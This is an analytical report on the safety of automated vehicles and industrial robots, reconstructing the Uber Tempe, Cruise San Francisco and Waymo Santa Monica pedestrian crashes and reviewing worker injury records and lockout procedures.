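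Companies are acting before the international standard is ready. In June 2026, Agility, which makes humanoids for industrial work, announced that it would implement a version of NVIDIA's Halos safety system for robots. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics* (2026) quotes Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, saying that safety has to be "validated across the entire system". That aim is sensible, but the announcement is not evidence that the robot can stop safely beside a person.

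### Why outsiders can rarely test these safeguards

The first obstacle to independent testing is access. Zoox owns and operates all its driverless cars and has never offered them for sale. A researcher could stage an encounter with one on a street, but this would be dangerous and would test only the car as a whole, not its individual safeguards. Measuring how often a backup detector compensates for a failure of the main system requires making the main system fail on purpose, which only the developer can readily do. The software also changes often, so a result may be out of date within months.

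US law doesn't require such a test. In its decision on Zoox, NHTSA stated that it has no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that the agency is working with outside experts to develop the first performance standards for these systems over the next three years.

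The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 5,000 cars without steering wheels or pedals over two years. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* provides for some supervision through operating authorisations, which the agency will issue and may expand as the technology matures. Regulators can see more than the public can, because Zoox asked for parts of its application to stay confidential. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) directed the public to redacted versions of the application, its appendices and Zoox's answers to the agency's questions.

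### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo (2023) says that a safety case for a driverless car should explain the system, the methods used to develop it, the metrics used to validate it and the results. For a backup detector, the argument might start with the claim that the car rarely hits a pedestrian whom the main system misses. Supporting claims would give the share of those pedestrians that the backup detects, the detection distance and the time the brakes need. Each claim would rest on a test, so a critic could challenge a specific number or assumption.

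In a framework published in August 2026, Zoox combines the risks from driving software, hardware and operations, including mistakes by remote staff, to estimate how many miles its fleet would drive per collision, per injury and per death. Zoox uses simulations to find conditions in which a collision is likely, then weights the results by how often the fleet encounters those conditions. The combined estimate has to meet a target based on human driving before any safety-relevant change.

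Zoox accepts that this average can hide rare emergencies, so it also tests the car in a separate set of simulated scenarios, where it must do at least as well as a normal human driver. It uses a closed course to stage some situations that are hard for perception, because simulators reproduce them poorly. Both are good ways to look for missed detections, but the framework gives no results from either.

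The framework also omits the main numbers. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026) points out that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers without defining "significantly" or giving its fleet's current safety figure. Readers can examine the method but can't check whether the cars meet that target.

Real driving can confirm only part of the estimate. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that three million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That may be reasonable for minor collisions, because they are fairly common. But in US traffic, only a little over one person dies per 100 million miles. Three million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is no higher than one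 per million miles, which is nearly a hundred times the US rate. For deaths, the estimate depends almost entirely on simulation and on assumptions about how people get hurt.

Waymo (2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria for deployment and describes who makes the decision. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, requires a third party to endorse its safety case before trucks run without a driver. This is better than a company approving its own work, because outside reviewers can challenge weak arguments and may see confidential data. The endorsement is stronger evidence for a backup detector if the reviewers see its test results and not only the plan for testing it.

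## Investigations of three pedestrian crashes

A safety case predicts what a car's safeguards will do in an emergency. After a crash, investigators can compare the design with what the car recorded, often to a tenth of a second. Enough public information is available about three collisions between automated cars and pedestrians in the United States to trace what each safeguard did. In Tempe in 2018, Uber's software kept changing how it classified a woman. In San Francisco in 2023, software from Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost track of another woman and then misread the collision. In Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child even though, according to the company, its software had detected her immediately.

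### Tempe: a label that kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) along a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows the software's output as recorded by the NTSB, the distance left to the point of impact, and the constant deceleration needed to stop the car in that distance, v²/(2 × distance). The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds.

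| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Distance | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 99 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two | 72 to 52 m | 2.8 to 3.8 m/s² |
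| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 48 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

For more than three seconds, moderate braking would have been enough to avoid the crash. The car slowed slightly near the end, but only because its route turned right at the next junction.

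The software did not predict that the woman would cross in front of the car. Because it discarded her tracking history whenever her label changed, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would continue up the lane beside the car, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Either way, the predicted path stayed clear of the car until the last second and a half.

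A tracker that kept the pedestrian's past positions, however it classified her, would have measured a steady sideways movement. It could have predicted from that movement, without using a label, that she would cross in front of the car.

A correct label alone would have been of limited help, because Uber's design did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept detecting that person and kept the label "pedestrian". A label that flickered between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" could have produced much the same sequence. The decision to discard the tracking history when the label changed made the classifier's mistakes far more dangerous.

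At 1.5 seconds, the woman had partly entered the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", treated her as stationary, and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds she had moved into that space, and the software registered an emergency.

A backup system that braked for anything in the car's lane, whatever its label, could have acted 1.5 seconds before impact. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 7 m/s², it would have cut the impact speed to about 19 mph. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, and at that rate it would have stopped just short of the pedestrian. Braking earlier would have required predicting that she would enter the lane.

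### The rules that kept the brakes off

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or required the braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. This second quantity is called jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. In an emergency, the software followed two rules:

1. It suppressed braking for one second. During this time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over.
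2. If the hazard was still there after the second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable within those limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the crash.

In Tempe, suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software then sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

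Suppose instead that the car had applied the full 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency. The car was then moving at 19.3 m/s (43 mph) and was 22.3 m away, so it would have reached her at

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) = 7.8 m/s

or 17 mph. A collision at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. The slower car would also have arrived 0.4 s later, when she might have been out of the way.

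This calculation ignores the time that brakes take to act and the jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s². With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 31 mph if the gentle slowing for the junction counts as a head start. The cap on jerk therefore raised the impact speed more than the cap on braking force did. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph with the same 7 m/s² cap.

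Removing only one of the two rules would have changed little. Without the one-second suppression, the software would have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and would have begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier. Without the rule against softening a crash, hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact, with 3.5 m left. Even with no lag, that would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

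The NTSB found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. This rule is difficult to defend, because hard braking reduces the injury if the hazard is real, and the software had already spent a second checking whether it was. Suppressing braking during that second at least had a reason, since Uber was worried about needless hard braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of their 37 recorded crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Sudden braking can cause such collisions, although the count doesn't show how many it caused.

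One crash is enough to show that this combination of rules could leave a pedestrian with almost no braking, because the software did what Uber had designed it to do. Judging whether a shorter delay would have been a good compromise would also require a count of the needless stops that the suppression prevented at the speeds the cars drove.

### Volvo's switched-off brakes

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

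The companies gave the NTSB two reasons. Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to prioritize one braking command over the other if both systems sent them at once.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle because her exact movements were uncertain. The simulated system detected her as a hazard at 50 m, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. If the driver did nothing, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

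There are reasons to treat Volvo's simulated result as an upper limit. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally at night with a pedestrian behind a bicycle. In AAA's tests a year later, cars travelling at only 25 mph hit an adult dummy in every night run. The NTSB reports that Volvo's pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The car was travelling at almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so an impact below 10 mph implies a reduction of more than 33 mph. That exceeds the system's stated ability, although the tyres could have delivered the steady braking of about 7 m/s² that it requires.

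Even so, braking at 1.4 seconds would very probably have been better than what happened. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Both obstacles to leaving the system on were real, but Uber had overcome them by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority in which circumstances.

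The two systems would still have shared some weaknesses, since both used the car's brakes and depended on recognising what lay ahead. But Volvo's system had its own sensors and classifier and no one-second delay, so a label that kept changing in Uber's software would not have stopped it from working.

### The operator as a safeguard

With Volvo's system off and Uber's braking suppressed, Uber relied on the operator to recognise a real emergency and take over. The software gave no alert when suppression began, so an operator who was not already watching the road could not know that the car had detected a hazard and was not braking for it.

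The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

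The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or at least softened the impact. Nothing blocked the view between the driver's seat and the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. An operator who took 1.5 s to react from then could have stopped the car by braking at about 2.5 m/s². In a test at the scene four nights later, a police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet (194 m). The officer knew where to look, so this distance is a best case, but it leaves a wide margin.

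The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The lapse was predictable. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop checking it, which is known as automation complacency. Until late 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

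A human supervisor can therefore be a useful safeguard only if something else keeps them attentive. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures are sensible and reduce lapses, but they don't ensure that a person will respond within a second.

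### What Uber's later simulation adds

Uber also changed the software so that it no longer suppressed braking. The new version braked hard even when this could only make a crash less severe, kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

The company then simulated the crash with the September 2018 version of the software. This version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Gentle braking of less than 3 m/s² from that point would have been enough to avoid hitting her, so the emergency rules would never have applied.

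This supports the view that prediction was the more important fault, but it can't show which change was responsible. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version contained other changes too. The new software also labelled the woman correctly, which the old software never did. And a test on the crash that prompted the changes is easy to pass, since the engineers knew exactly what the software had to get right.

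Uber reported that dropping the suppression had not increased false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where it had used the suppression. The lower speed was itself a strong safeguard. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 12 m. If the Tempe car had been driving at that speed and recognised the emergency at the same 22 m, it would have stopped with 10 m to spare.

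### San Francisco: an obstacle without a label

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by technical experts.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

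The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent in its lane. Its software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that accelerating leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens.

The unexpected then happened in the next lane. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider whether two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The rest went as follows:

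| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 | The Cruise software loses its track of her, then labels and tracks her only intermittently |
| 0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead; the car is doing 18.4 mph |
| 0.41 | A collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
| 0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
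| 0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer, having detected occupied space |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |

The car braked because it detected an obstacle without tracking it as a pedestrian. This label-free detection worked as a backup should. When the software could no longer classify the object in front of the car, it treated it as a possible person and ordered an emergency stop. But the order came so late that the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact.

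The technical experts found that the car could have avoided her completely if it had started to brake when she entered its lane. From 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), braking at 9 m/s² takes 3.8 m, which leaves only 2.8 m, or about a third of a second, for the software to send the brake command and the brakes to build up force. The software took 0.53 s to send the command, and hard braking began at least a quarter of a second after that, when the car had already hit her. With that brake delay, the software would have had to send the command almost instantly to avoid her. A slightly later command could still have softened the impact.

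There was a better opportunity to stop earlier, when the Nissan hit the woman. The Cruise car was still about 23 m from the place where it would hit her, and with a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking at about 1.5 m/s² would have stopped it. Some Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event. They may be right, but a car designed to slow down for a collision in the next lane could have stopped without braking hard or knowing where she would land.

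### A fallback manoeuvre that made the injury worse

The Cruise car's front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath it 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to move again.

This was a fallback manoeuvre. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying still and pulling over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software classified this impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

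The software misclassified the collision because it had lost track of the woman. It inferred the type of collision from the objects it was tracking just before the impact, when the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not label or track them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

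The car stopped because of a check that was not designed to find people. The woman's body was holding the car back, and one front wheel began to spin. About two seconds later, the software treated the wheel slip as a loss of normal control and began to slow the car gradually. The car stopped about three seconds after that, 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Without the check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). The check helped because it did not depend on perception.

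Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear that it had hit a person, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a short wait for remote help would have been justified, and that no car should move after a crash until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including under the car. Even a ten-second wait would have given the workers a few seconds to look before the car moved. They could still have made a mistake, as the remote worker in Austin did about the school bus, but it would have been hard to miss that the car had hit a person.

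Cruise may have preferred moving because its cars had repeatedly blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews that year. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents could have influenced the design. Pulling over is usually the better choice after a minor scrape, but a car that moves when it should have stayed put can crush someone. That is far worse than delaying traffic with an unnecessary stop, so the software should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay.

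Industry documents often call the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The name is misleading here because the car had reached a stable stop before the manoeuvre began.

### What the recall fixed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the company, a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. The remedy deals with what happened after the impact, and does not make the car brake sooner for a woman entering its lane or slow down after a collision in the next lane.

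Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations of similar situations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because one event provides little evidence of frequency. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet could have one such collision as often as every three and a half months or as rarely as about every three years.

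The recall report says that the Nissan threw the woman "onto the ground in the immediate path" of the Cruise car. Koopman's sources indicate that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran over her, as a remote worker described. The difference matters because a person on the bonnet should be easier to detect than one lying in the blind area near the bumper.

All of these details warrant caution because the experts' report is heavily redacted and the lawyers interviewed only available employees and contractors. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise in the most favourable light possible. Cruise's first accounts were worse, since the video it gave to journalists ended at the moment of impact and its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash. The Tempe record is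 stronger because federal investigators examined the data themselves and could check Uber's recordings of the car's motion against Volvo's.

### Santa Monica: when the label was not the problem

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. She had minor injuries.

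NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March 3, describes the crash. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and hit her near its front right headlight. It stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

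If Waymo's account is right, neither a better classifier nor a lidar backup would have helped much, because a sensor can't detect a child hidden behind an SUV. The situation was also harder than the future US test with parked cars, in which the child dummy takes 1.7 s from coming into view to reaching the middle of the car's path. A child running at 3 m/s would cover the same distance in 0.8 s.

Unlike in the San Francisco crash, the car stayed where it was after the impact until a person had assessed the situation. Koopman recommends this response, although the case here was easier because the girl got up and walked to the kerb.

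Waymo is still the only source for the claim of immediate detection. The NTSB has confirmed from video that the car braked, but its preliminary account doesn't give the moment of detection or the speed at impact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a tracking site's copy of Waymo's mandatory crash report, lists a speed of 6 mph, but that figure also comes from Waymo and so is not independent confirmation.

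### Would a human have done worse?

Waymo says its "peer-reviewed model" predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph in the same situation. The statement doesn't give the reaction time the model assumes or the distance at which the girl became visible, but the three speeds allow a rough check.

Assume that car and human brake equally hard, at 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 m later, and at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) that is

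2.3 / 7.6 = 0.30 s

With braking of 9 m/s² the difference is 0.23 s, and with 5 m/s² it is 0.42 s. Waymo's comparison therefore implies that its car began to brake roughly 0.2 to 0.4 s before an attentive person would have, which is believable. The comparison may even overestimate the human driver, because drivers often need a second or more to react to a surprise, and such a driver would probably have hit her without slowing at all.

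On these assumptions, the human would have hit her too. She came from the car's left and had almost reached its right side when it hit her. If the human had braked 0.3 s later, the car would have arrived about 0.2 s sooner, when she was closer to the middle of its front.

The weak point is the phrase "in this same situation", which puts the human at 17 mph as well. Braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed. Waymo's car lost 17² − 6² over the distance it had, so a car that braked just as hard over that distance would have stopped completely from

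√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

This result doesn't depend on how hard the car braked. A slower car also travels a shorter distance before its brakes act, which raises the threshold slightly. If the Waymo car had been in the same place when the girl appeared but travelling about 1 mph slower, it would have stopped before reaching her. With a reaction time of 0.3 s for the car and 0.6 s for the human, a person driving at 13 mph would also have stopped in time.

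A careful driver might have chosen such a speed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off. The agency is asking whether the car showed appropriate caution in those circumstances. Waymo's comparison leaves out this question, since it starts when the girl appears. Many human drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, so the answer also depends on which drivers the car is compared with.

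The 15 mph limit around the school ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking that limit moments earlier, but the published figures don't establish this. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before it braked by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s², and this one had recently pulled away from a stop sign. Only the recorded speeds can show whether the car broke the limit. Whether 17 mph was sensible beside a line of cars with children getting out is a separate question.

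Waymo calls the reduced impact speed a demonstration of its system's safety benefit. The crash is a plausible example of a fast reaction, and an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But it is one event, which Waymo chose to compare with a model, and the company has not published how the model works for this case. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records include one earlier collision between a Waymo car and a child. Two collisions can't establish a rate without the number of miles driven near children, and a good reaction in one of them does not show that the cars usually approach schools slowly enough.

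NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash as an ongoing investigation, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the crash in its November report on Waymo and school buses but did not report an outcome. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users and its speed during the event, and for documents on how its cars detect children and groups of children. Waymo's answers are blank in the public copy of its reply.

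## Accident reports on workers injured by robots

Investigators of the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco could recover what the cars' software had detected and when. Reports on workers injured by robots rarely contain such information, but they do describe what people were doing near the machines, which was very often repairing, checking or unjamming them.

### The death in Goseong

On the evening of November 7, 2023, a robot at a pepper-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and fatally crushed his head and chest. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots. The robot's task was to lift boxes of peppers and stack them on pallets.

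Early news reports described a misclassification. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* reported that police had told the Yonhap news agency the robot had apparently identified the man as a box. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gave the same explanation.

A day later the police gave a different account, reported in the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the local station, said the machine simply moved boxes onto pallets and did not use advanced AI. A second officer said its sensors identify boxes, and that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably set off the arm. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the officer said.

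If that is right, the sensor correctly detected a box. The police didn't specify the type of sensor, but nothing in their description suggests a learned classifier or a way to detect people. A more accurate box detector would have triggered the same movement.

The man was within the robot's reach because he was checking its sensor. According to Sarkar's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (2023), sensor problems had already delayed a test run by two days. Testing a box sensor can involve holding a box in front of it, which would explain the video, although the police did not confirm this.

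It is unclear from the published accounts whether the robot had a fence, or whether the man had gone through a gate in one. Korean rules require a fence at least 1.8 m high around an industrial robot, or devices such as pressure-sensitive mats where a fence is impractical, according to *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다*, an April 2026 analysis in the Korean newspaper 세계일보. Whatever the plant had installed, the arm evidently had power and could respond to its sensor while he was beside it.

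The police initially thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, and no final finding or court ruling appears to have become public since. The Korean newspaper still repeated the first explanation, misclassification, in 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599* lists the death as harm from an AI system. Anyone who counts misclassification injuries from such sources will include a case that probably involved no classifier.

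WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) gives a clearer explanation of a similar death at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia. A worker accidentally triggered a palletising robot's light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped him against steel rollers. The factory had added a gate to the fence after the robot went into service, and a person could squeeze through a gap without setting off any safety device. The robot's power was still on when he went in.

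### What the injury records show

Three US studies have searched official records for robot accidents. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) covers deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers must file. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries.

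| Study | Period | Cases | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues, severe injuries | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues, Ohio claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

In the remaining 75 Ohio claims, the type of robot was unclear. Mobile robots account for 30% of the severe accidents but only 6% of the Ohio claims. The studies cover different years and kinds of injury, so the difference doesn't show that mobile robots are more dangerous. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile ones mainly fractured legs and feet.

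Layne found that at least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share of maintenance deaths is probably higher, because maintenance appears in 42% of cases from the first half of the period and 73% from the second, when the written descriptions were more detailed.

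The Korean newspaper 세계일보 counted 26 deaths from industrial robots in Korea between 2014 and 2024. About 60% of accidents happened during repair, inspection or preparation, and in about 83% of those the workers had not stopped the robot. This suggests that about half of all the accidents (0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50) happened during such work on a robot that was still running. An engineering professor told the newspaper that missing or faulty guards cause about 60% of robot accidents. The two groups of accidents probably overlap, since people often open a guard to make a repair.

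The Ohio study can't test the professor's figure. Suresh and colleagues tried to find out whether each robot had a cage around it, but 55% of the claims did not contain enough information to tell. Of the others, 336 involved a robot without a cage and 150 a robot with one. The robot had no power in at least 202 claims, so it can't have hurt anyone by acting on a wrong label. A fifth of all the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts.

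The number of Ohio claims fell by about half over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they had no reliable count of exposed workers, so they could not calculate an injury rate.

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues had a category for accidents in which a robot misperceived someone. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which typically repeat a programmed movement and have no classifier. The records therefore provide almost no evidence for or against learned detectors. They also end between 2017 and 2024, too early to reveal much about humanoid robots.

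### Workers inside the guards

Maintenance takes people inside the fence or light curtain, and several individual reports show what can happen next.

Many robot cells have an interlock, a switch on the door that stops the robot when the door opens. In 2019, a US worker troubleshooting a laser went into a machine and closed the interlocked door behind him, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The machine's robotic arm then struck him. Closing the door presumably signaled to the controller that the cell was ready to run, although he was still inside.

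The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the robots so he could check the repair. He watched two complete cycles, but during the third he stepped into one robot's area and its arm came down on his head.

Similar accidents still happen. In June 2025, a temporary worker on a Japanese welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a fixture to check the equipment, and the robot trapped him. He died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*.

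In April 2025, a robot arm crushed a mechanic at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan while he was working on a machine that washes parts. His widow's lawsuit alleges that someone had bypassed the washer's safety mechanism with a special key, which let him work there while the arm could still move. The washer's supplier replied that safe working procedures at Stellantis would have prevented the accident. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, citing the Detroit News' account of the court papers, says they also claim that a colleague had reported the robot system moving in a test mode two days earlier. The court has not yet established whether anyone used the key, or who did.

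A robot killed another worker in Goseong county in September 2026, at a food factory. Workers had stopped a palletising robot to deal with a problem during a test. The company says staff then moved people out and restarted the robot without noticing that one man was still inside, tidying goods on the pallet (이, 2026, *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*). He died four days later.

Sensors can work as designed and still leave someone unprotected. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a preliminary report from Washington State, describes a driverless forklift that stopped in 2015 when its sensors detected an obstacle, probably a strip of plastic wrapping. Investigators believe a worker reached under the raised forks to remove the strip. Once the strip was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him, because he was outside the area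 its sensors covered.

The vehicle's label-free detection had correctly stopped it. The weakness was that it restarted automatically once its sensor field was empty, even though someone could still be in danger. The manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the forklift still until someone reset it. Requiring a reset after every stop would not have depended on the worker remembering this, but the vehicle would have stood idle more often. Colleagues said that loose plastic frequently set off the alarms.

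A learned person detector inside a robot cell could prevent some of these deaths by blocking a restart while anyone was there. It would need to recognise people who are kneeling, leaning into machinery or largely hidden by it. Fraunhofer's detector had trouble in those conditions, so a learned detector would be a useful addition to cutting the power but a poor replacement for it.

### Lockout and slow-speed manual mode

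Lockout means isolating a machine from its power before anyone enters and making sure that nobody can switch it back on. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Stop the machine and disconnect every source of energy, including compressed air and hydraulic pressure.
2. Have each person who will enter put their own padlock on the disconnected switch, with a name tag, and keep the key.
3. Release any stored energy and support parts that could fall, such as a raised arm.
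4. Try to start the machine, to confirm that it stays dead.

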